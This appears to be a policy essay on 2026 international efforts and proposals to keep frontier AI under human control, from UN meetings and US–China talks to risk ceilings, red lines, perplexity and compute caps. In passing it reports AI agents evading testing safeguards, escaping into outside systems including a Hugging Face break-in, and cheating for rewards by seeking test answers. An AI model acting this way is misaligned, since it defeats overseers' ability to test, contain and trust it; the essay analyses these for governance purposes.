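Finland and Norway led the next attempt on 21 September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) warns that AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. The signatories say AI must remain under human "direction, oversight and control".

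The Finnish page lists 22 people who signed the call. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the European Commission, and the other 21 are leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including both the president and the prime minister of Finland. Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute instead counted 22 countries. The 20 countries have about 500 million people, or 6% of the world's population. Including the rest of the European Union raises the share to nearly 10%. The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign, though the call remains open to other leaders.

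The presidents of Kenya and South Africa did sign the call. The Group of 77's statements earlier in the year had not mentioned loss of control, so these signatures are evidence that some developing-country governments worry about it too. The signatories also want stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access to AI's benefits, which is those countries' main concern.

The signatories made three requests:

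- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

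Testing before deployment might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. A rule for such models would have to apply before training or internal use, unless "deployment" includes internal use.

The proposed institution is the most original part of the call. Its thresholds would describe capabilities that evaluators can test, rather than the probability of a catastrophe, which they can't measure. For example, the institution might set a threshold at the ability to carry out AI research without human help. A developer whose model reached that threshold in testing would report the result, inspectors would check it, and the institution would call governments to a meeting.

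The call doesn't specify what would happen at the meeting, or whether the developer would have to stop work until it ended. Governments would get information and a hearing, roughly what Argentina was owed over the pulp mills, but only after the model existed. The 2001 articles on hazardous activities require the host state to notify its neighbours before it authorises the work. A threshold set well below the dangerous capability would give governments more time.

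They might also spend the meeting arguing about whether the model had crossed the threshold. METR could not determine this for Anthropic's July models, even after reviewing the company's report. An international institution would need better access than METR had, and the two countries that host most developers have not agreed to give it any.

### The same week at the United Nations

Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity and don't need UN approval for their findings. On the day of the Finnish and Norwegian call, the panel published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Researchers had long warned that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and the panel argued that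 all three had now come together in a real system. It concluded that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", because safeguards designed today might fail once AI agents can understand them and plan around them.

The panel suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, since a local failure could spread across borders. It added that countries have a practical reason to share incident reports, because no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

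*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, estimates neither the probability nor the timing of a severe loss of control, so it gives governments no level of risk to work with. It offers options from fields such as aviation instead of recommendations. In *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, the Associated Press reporter Borenstein (2026) described the danger in the brief as "slight but real", but the panel avoided estimating how large the danger is.

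#### Guterres and Trump

The next day, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the "responsible pacing of AI" and further safeguards in his farewell address to the General Assembly. He wanted a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, and asked the leading countries to share information about dangers and cooperate on testing (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*). He compared this with Cold War rivals' arrangements to prevent a nuclear catastrophe.

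Guterres had raised the problem of consent more directly in July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in Geneva. "An experiment is being run on our own societies," he said, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026). But a Secretary-General can't require any state to act, and he didn't propose a specific pace or limit.

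Less than an hour after Guterres spoke in September, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He gave three main reasons. He would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He thought that whichever country won the race to superintelligence would win overall. And he said that the people predicting disaster from AI had also claimed that global warming would kill everyone within 12 years. He added that the US Department of Justice would watch AI closely.

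The first reason has some force because slower development would delay benefits. But it leaves unexplained why American regulation would be less stifling than an international agreement. The second holds only if the winner can control what it has built. The comparison with climate change is the weakest. Borenstein traces it to a 2018 UN report on the danger of passing 1.5°C, but that report contained no prediction that everyone would die. Even if climate scientists had been badly wrong, their mistake would be little evidence about AI.

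#### The Security Council

On 23 September France, which held the Security Council presidency that month, convened a meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as the Council's first meeting specifically on that subject. Bengio spoke first, followed by the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

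Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). He wanted democratic processes and governments "accountable to the people they serve" to shape those decisions, with international cooperation. This is a notable concession from a developer, but the arrangement would do more for Americans than for Kenyans, because the US government is not accountable to Kenyans.

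*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* argued that "decisions that affect us all should be made by us all", which is close to the all-affected principle. Bengio asked for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and a rule that developers show independent experts that a system is safe to train as well as to deploy. He also rejected the companies' argument that they would slow down but are trapped in a race, saying that they can slow down.

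The UN Security Council meeting was a briefing and involved no negotiation. The United States again rejected international controls, while China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Either country could veto a binding resolution. Aguirre welcomed the week's speeches but argued that countries needed to act themselves, for instance by barring companies that fail basic safety requirements from their markets. Countries without AI developers could do this too, though losing customers in one small country would have little effect on a large company.

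### The United States and China

Trump objected to a worldwide scheme, but he had agreed with President Xi Jinping during a visit to China in May 2026 that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the agreement, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

The United States and China agreed on more details at a summit in Washington in late September. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's "risks and benefits", which would next meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The announcement used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, to mean AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments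 confirmed the incident channel.

Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and began renting servers in China, a quick warning could help both countries contain it and avoid mistaking it for a deliberate attack. The channel would not make an escape less likely, and the announcement does not oblige either country to warn anyone else.

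A modest arrangement can still come before a larger one. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than seven weeks before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. But the treaty also followed years of earlier talks.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement he described appears broader than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

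As Bessent described it, the Shenzhen agreement restricts how armies use AI, not how companies develop it. He said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, but that American companies had to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The two leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

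These talks matter more than most of the multilateral statements because they involve the two governments that could stop most frontier development. They are also the least inclusive, since most people live in neither country.

### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies signed a joint declaration in Paris. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral AI.

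OpenAI and Anthropic made promises to nine foreign governments, but the United States, where both companies are based, did not sign. Neither did China, Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. The nine countries have about 340 million people in total, slightly fewer than the United States.

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) describes the opportunities and risks of frontier AI as "inherently global", because development, deployment and effects all cross borders. It also states that no country, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. These statements could have some legal weight, because a government that has signed them would struggle to argue later that it could not foresee harm abroad from a developer on its territory.

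One clause deals directly with transboundary harm. Policymakers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders". Such laws, if governments wrote them, would help a Kenyan clinic that wanted to sue an American developer. But the clause does not promise to create them, and the International Court of Justice held in the nuclear tests cases that a public statement binds a state only if the state intends to be bound. The clause is also meant to give AI companies "legal certainty for their economic development". Laws written for that purpose might cap what victims can recover, as the nuclear conventions have often done. The clause also gives the people at risk no say before the harm occurs.

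The developers made more specific promises. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate". They also agreed to build mechanisms to shut down models, "including during training and internal use", which covers internal models that testing before deployment could miss. However, the shutdown promise applies only to operations "within their control", so it may not help with an agent that has already copied itself to someone else's servers.

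All the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public collection of them, which could be valuable to governments that lack the expertise to test models themselves. Their commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems was vaguer. They only recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents and of exploring whether a new cooperation mechanism would help.

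Developers also have to follow safety standards set or recognised by "competent national authorities". For OpenAI and Anthropic, the most important authority is in a country that did not sign. The declaration has no enforcement procedure and sets no level of risk. It cites the Seoul commitments as groundwork but does not assess whether the companies kept them. It also does not ask for new thresholds of intolerable risk, so on thresholds the signatories promised less than the companies had in 2024.

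### The proposed Manchester Compact

Three weeks later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called for an agreement that would include more powerful countries. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The members include the United States, China, India and Brazil. Kenya is not a member, but the African Union represents it there.

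The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

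Burnham was worried that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He had discussed the danger with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, and with Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the Miami summit, and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

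The compact's central principle is that humans must always retain control over AI. Taken literally, this would allow no chance of losing control, but no test can show that the chance is zero. Governments would need to decide how much evidence of control a developer must produce, or how small the remaining risk must be. Burnham has not yet proposed a standard for either.

The G20 cannot make binding law and normally works by consensus. Trump would therefore have to accept at least part of what he rejected at the United Nations, or the other members would have to go ahead without the United States. He might accept the compact's modest aims on transparency and incidents more readily than a limit on development, since he has already agreed to an incident channel with China.

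None of the steps below is a treaty.

| Step | Who took part | Main promise or proposal | Level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Study shared risks together | None |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Define intolerable risks and stay below them | Each company decides |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | Identify thresholds for severe risk | None agreed |
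| Call for Control, 21 September 2026 | Leaders and ministers of 20 countries, and the European Commission president | Explore an institution that convenes states | Capability thresholds, not yet defined |
| UN meetings, 21–23 September 2026 | UN officials, scientists, governments and company heads | No joint promise | None |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | US and China | Dialogue and incident channel | None |
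| Paris Declaration, 9 November 2026 | 9 countries and 9 companies | Common evaluation, disclosure and shutdown mechanisms | None |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November 2026 | US and China | Human involvement in military decisions | None |
| Manchester Compact, proposed 30 November 2026 | Britain, for the G20 | Human control, openness and independent checks | None proposed |

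## Proposals for an agreed limit on frontier AI risk

Governments have not agreed how much risk from frontier AI is acceptable, but scientists, campaigners and AI companies have proposed ways to set a limit. Some proposals would cap the probability of a catastrophe. Others would cap something easier to observe, such as a model's abilities or the computing power used to train it, or require developers to slow down when agreed warning signs appear.

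### A ceiling on the chance of extinction

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has proposed a numerical limit. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes him as reasoning that if a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year is acceptable, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform's summary of a podcast interview with him gives one in 100 million as an annual limit.

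The choice of number makes an enormous difference. For a world of 8.2 billion people:

| Chance of extinction each year | Expected deaths a year | Chance over a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82 million | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 820,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 8,200 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100 million | 82 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 1 in 10 million |

A ceiling of one in 10,000 would still allow about two-thirds as many expected deaths as the world's roads cause in a year. One in a million is close to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of the annual extinction risk from all natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Russell's ceiling is at least 100 times lower than one in a million.

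His starting point is open to dispute. American regulators' target for reactor-core damage, one in 10,000 a year, is a thousand times higher than the figure he uses. Reducing their target by the same factor of 10 to 100 would give a ceiling on extinction risk between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. Dutch guidelines for chemical plants would lead to a far stricter limit than his. They allow an accident that kills ten people once in 100,000 years, and cut the allowed frequency a hundredfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. Extending that rule to 8.2 billion deaths would give roughly one in 10²³ a year, which no developer could demonstrate.

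Economists who count the benefits of AI get much higher estimates of acceptable risk. In Charles Jones's model, even the most cautious planner would accept a one-off 1.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% annual growth. Russell's method leaves benefits out. That is easier to defend for nuclear reactors than for AI, because people can generate electricity in other ways, but AI might cure diseases that nothing else can.

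Russell told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", so there would be one limit for extinction and others for smaller disasters. Governments would then have to divide each limit among developers. If ten companies equally shared a worldwide limit of one in 100 million, each company's limit would be one in a billion.

#### The Compton constant

A developer would also have to show that its risk was under the ceiling. Nuclear engineers do this by combining the failure rates of parts. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and each of two emergency pumps fails one time in 100, the chance of all three failures in a year is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in ten million. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent. The failures at Fukushima in 2011 were not, because one tsunami flooded most of the backup generators. AI safeguards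 could also fail together if a capable model learned to plan around them all.

The number can't come from experience either. Statisticians have a rule of thumb that if nothing has gone wrong in *n* years, one can be 95% confident that the yearly risk is below 3/*n*. By this rule, showing that a yearly risk is below one in 100 million would take 300 million years without a catastrophe.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and three colleagues try to make the estimate less of a guess. They define the *Compton constant* as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's reported threshold for the risk of igniting the atmosphere, though the paper gives his figure as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in the original magazine article.

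"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" measured how well weaker AI models could supervise stronger ones in four games. It rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. At that gap, supervision worked about 52% of the time in debates but 10% of the time when the stronger model was hiding a flaw in computer code. Tegmark has put the Compton constant, the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control, at about 90%.

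That number deserves little confidence, because developers would use many safeguards together and a game is a poor imitation of a superintelligence trying to escape. But the method makes a developer's assumptions visible, so others can test them. The paper also points out that the overall risk depends on how often people take it. If each new generation of AI has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance of at least one escape in a decade is 18% with a new generation every six months and under 10% with one every year.

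Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model meets Russell's ceiling, so adopting the ceiling would amount to a ban. A 2025 post on the OECD's AI website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, accepts this. Nuclear regulators set the required level of safety even if an applicant does not yet know how to reach it, and the post argues that AI regulators should do the same. This is a fair answer to a developer who finds the standard inconvenient, but it doesn't explain how a regulator should judge whether a developer's calculation is sound.

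A ceiling would also do little to limit the risk from countries that rejected it. If every member stayed below one in 100 million and one outsider ran a 1% risk, the world would still face a risk of about 1%.

### Red lines

A *red line* is a specified AI capability or use to be prohibited whatever its benefits. Setting one does not require estimating a probability. More than 300 prominent people have signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profit groups launched in September 2025. The signatories include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anthropic's chief information security officer. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. As of December 2026, governments have not done so.

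The campaign deliberately does not endorse a particular list. Its examples include letting AI launch nuclear weapons, deploying models that help people build weapons of mass destruction, developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of them, and developing AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation.

The last example shows how much a limit depends on its wording. According to the OECD post, self-replication is fairly easy to define because inspectors can look for identifiable actions. But an agent might copy itself to a second server because a customer asked it to finish a job faster. The exception for human authorisation is a larger problem. With one signature, a company could authorise its models to improve their successors for a whole year, and it would then comply with the limit while doing what worries people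 most.

Other dangers are harder to define. The post discusses a ban on AI "power-seeking", which might or might not cover a model that requests more computing power for a harmless task. It recommends describing examples of clearly acceptable and clearly forbidden behaviour, then working through the cases in between until little doubt remains. Policymakers would set the limit, and developers would have to prove that their systems stay within it.

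The post concedes that developers "probably" cannot provide strict proof for today's models. They don't understand in enough detail how a model produces its answers, and people keep finding prompts that get round its restrictions. Passing a million random tests is weak evidence when an attacker is searching for the one prompt that works. Requiring strict proof would therefore keep many existing models off the market, and governments that depend on those models would be tempted to settle for weaker evidence.

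The campaign suggests enforcement through a treaty, national licences and penalties, and an international body that checks compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It cites the 1997 treaty against landmines as proof that smaller countries can make binding rules without the great powers. But the United States, China and Russia never joined that treaty, and five European members decided in 2025 to leave because they feared Russia. The treaty still helped, because its members had mines of their own to give up. A red-lines treaty without the United States or China would mostly prohibit work that its members don't do, because most countries have no frontier AI. Its members could still bar products that break its rules from their markets.

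### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a more flexible series of limits that developers could pass once they had shown enough safeguards. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, set this out in *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They would restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would loosen the limits as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. They also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose control of it.

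Their yardstick is *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. As a language model reads, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a word. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, where *p* is the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published a week earlier, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that companies can compare their progress by perplexity. The post also includes OpenAI's own scores, which *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists. The last column assumes that the scores use natural logarithms and count each piece of a word separately.

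| | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Companies can measure perplexity, which gives it a clear advantage over a probability of extinction. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a natural metric for setting limits. But nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which score, so a government that set the limit at 0.72 would be guessing which abilities it had allowed.

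The score also covers only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks such as writing code. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little on OpenAI's graph. Nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit just below GPT-4's score would hardly have slowed OpenAI in that time.

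Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but objects that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a cap would push them to use more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most worrying, because a model that earns rewards for results can learn to get them by cheating, as OpenAI's agents did when they looked for test answers at Hugging Face.

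Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of how much a cap would achieve. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best such models overall. If this held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over neatly, since companies under a cap would put more effort into whatever it didn't cover.

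The proposal also doesn't provide for enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that it includes no first limit, inspector or penalty. In Pachocki's version, each company would adopt common limits individually. Altman thinks the discussion could support an accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September, but that accord is voluntary too (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company outside the group, or a whole country, would be free to continue development.

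A perplexity cap would at first reduce the leading company's advantage, since the leader would reach the cap before anyone else and the others could catch up. People often suspect that leading companies propose limits to protect their lead, and that suspicion is more plausible for the second part of the plan. Proving that safeguards are good enough could be so expensive that only the richest companies could move on to the next level.

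Perplexity looks more useful as one of several warning signs than as the limit itself. A sharp fall would be a reason for inspectors to examine a model more closely, but a flat score would not show that the model was safe.

### Compute caps and bans

Computing power is harder to hide than a training method. Frontier developers need thousands of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make, and their data centres use a great deal of electricity. A limit on the number of calculations in a training run would therefore be easier to check than a limit on what the finished model can do.

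The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the most detailed draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 is thought to have needed, and require approval for runs above 10²². Owners would have to register any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading model from 2023, and accept monitoring. The registration threshold is set at 16 because that many H100s, each managing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, would take almost five years to reach the ban's limit, while 10,000 could reach it in about three days.

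The United States and China would lead the agreement. People could keep using existing AI applications, but members would withhold chips from countries that stayed out and could act against any of them that tried to build superintelligence, potentially with force. This is the only proposal here that seriously addresses countries that don't join, but many governments would find these measures alarming, and a mistaken accusation could start a war between nuclear powers.

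Better methods would also weaken any cap on computing power. If developers needed only a third as much computing power each year to get the same result, then after four years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what once took 8 × 10²⁵. The leading companies may already be surprisingly efficient. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each, and often far fewer. A cap at 10²⁶, the threshold in the Future of Life Institute's model liability bill, would have allowed most of them.

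The draft treaty deals with this by also restricting research into more efficient training. That closes the gap, but inspectors would have to watch what scientists study and publish, and an international body would decide which mathematics was too dangerous. People who fear an AI catastrophe may still think this worthwhile, but it goes much further than nuclear inspection, in which the IAEA counts uranium and visits reactors but does not forbid anyone to publish physics.

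In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, urges governments to explicitly ban superintelligence in law now instead of waiting for another warning shot. *A Narrow Path* (2024), an earlier plan by Miotti and several colleagues, proposed preventing anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would also have banned AI that improves other AI or can break out of its environment, and used licences tied partly to computing power.

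A ban on superintelligence should come early, some would argue, because it might be impossible to enforce after the first superintelligence is built. But nobody can test for superintelligence before it exists, so officials would have to enforce an early ban using imperfect proxies such as computing power and abilities. A ban could also delay needed medical treatments.

According to Axios' *First look*, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than prohibit it. Several companies in several countries would work towards it slowly, sharing nearly everything except the models themselves so that outsiders could check their work. This partly answers the objection that a treaty would hand control of AI to a single government or company. Participation would still be limited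 to countries that already had such companies or could attract them.

### Slowing down when warning signs appear

Russell told Fortune (2026) that the heads of the main AI companies each want to "disarm", but that investors would remove any who did so alone. A conditional slowdown is meant to address this problem by having each side slow down only if the others do.

In June 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who runs the company's research institute, argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* reports that they wanted developers to be able to verify that rivals had stopped, so that nobody could use a pause to get ahead in secret. Anthropic promised to help build the necessary systems but gave few details.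 OpenAI had said the day before that democratic governments, not companies, must decide the rules.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, has a more specific plan for governments. Negotiating a permanent speed limit with China would be hopeless, Wagman argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), but both countries would lose if AI escaped control. They should therefore agree on signs that a dangerous ability is getting close, and on the work that must slow or stop when those signs appear. Wagman's examples include:

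- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities
- unusual jumps in the use of computing power
- development methods that make it much harder for people to see what a model is doing

Triggers like these can work without anyone knowing the probability of a catastrophe, but the parties must decide how to handle false alarms. Suppose a pact has ten warning signs, each with an independent 5% chance of going off by mistake in any quarter. If one sign is enough to stop work, the chance of a needless halt each quarter is 40%. Requiring three signs in the same quarter cuts that to about 1%, but developers could then continue despite a real danger that set off only one or two.

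Somebody also has to report the signs and act on them. OpenAI spotted an escaped agent early, but that did not prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Dario Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, which would help. Wagman thinks this addresses the problem within a company but not between rival countries, because China would have no reason to trust evaluators that the United States had chosen.

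Wagman accepts that no inspection system would catch every cheat and aims to make cheating a bad bet. If secret work would be worth *G* to a country, inspectors would catch it with probability *q*, and being caught would forfeit the gain and cost a penalty *C*, cheating doesn't pay when:

*C* > *G* × (1 − *q*)/*q*

The penalty must exceed the gain from cheating if inspectors have an even chance of detecting it, and must be more than four times the gain if they would catch only one cheat in five. A country that expected superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might regard no penalty as large enough, so the pact would need very good detection or leaders who feared losing control more than they wanted to win.

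The Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body whose risk group Wagman used to chair, offers one model for dealing with countries outside the pact. It publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then treat those countries as risky, which makes their trade and borrowing more expensive, and most of the listed countries change their laws. The same method could work on a small country that offered to host an AI company fleeing the pact. It would have much less effect on the United States or China, and if either left the pact, the other would probably resume the AI race.

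Of the proposals so far, this one seems the most likely to interest the two main host states, because neither has to give anything up until there is evidence of danger. It also postpones the hardest argument, over whether to stop, until developers' models are becoming most valuable. Developers would then be most reluctant to stop and would have every reason to call the warning a false alarm.

### Would other countries have a say?

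A country with no frontier developer would have its strongest claim to influence when a probability ceiling is being set. Kenyan diplomats could argue about whether 820,000 expected deaths a year is too many without help from computer scientists, and the UN General Assembly could vote on a number. They would have far less influence over deciding whether a developer had met the ceiling, because the evidence would belong to the developer. A higher ceiling with strict inspection could therefore protect Kenya better than a low ceiling with lenient inspection.

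Smaller countries have already helped to shape the red-lines campaign. Its organisers say they have worked with diplomats from more than twenty countries and that the same six dangers came up at every workshop. Two of these dangers, mass manipulation and harm to children, have little to do with extinction and affect even countries that build little AI. Such countries could write a treaty by themselves, but the main developers might ignore it.

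Under OpenAI's plan for perplexity limits, people around the world would have almost no say. Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but the companies would choose the measure, publish the scores and presumably propose the numbers. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* similarly said in 2023 that people around the world should "democratically decide on the bounds" of AI, but that OpenAI did not yet know how to design a process for this. Three years later, OpenAI has proposed a measure but still has no such process.

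Under a cap on computing power, influence would depend on who makes the chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. The Netherlands could demand a real part in the negotiations in return for controlling its exports, while Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold.

A pact between Washington and Beijing to slow AI development would probably leave everyone else out, at least at the start. Countries have been excluded in a similar way from decisions about money laundering. In February 2024, the Financial Action Task Force put Kenya on its "grey list", although Kenya isn't a member and had no vote on the decision. But other countries could help make an AI pact work. The 1996 nuclear test ban is still not in force, but it already has a network of monitoring sites in 89 countries, and every state that has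 signed can see the data. Neutral countries could supply inspectors for an AI pact, since neither rival would accept the other's, and could insist on seeing what the inspectors found.

An AI agreement could borrow a voting rule from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. Its members can tighten limits by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others, and the result binds every member. An AI treaty could require a separate majority of countries without frontier developers before anyone raised the risk limit. Countries with frontier developers would then need consent from most of the governments they were endangering, but no single government could block them. Developing countries won their vote on ozone partly because China and India could have undone the treaty by making the chemicals themselves.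 Most countries cannot make a similar threat about frontier AI, so they would have to bargain with other things, such as their markets, their data and their willingness to enforce the rules at home.
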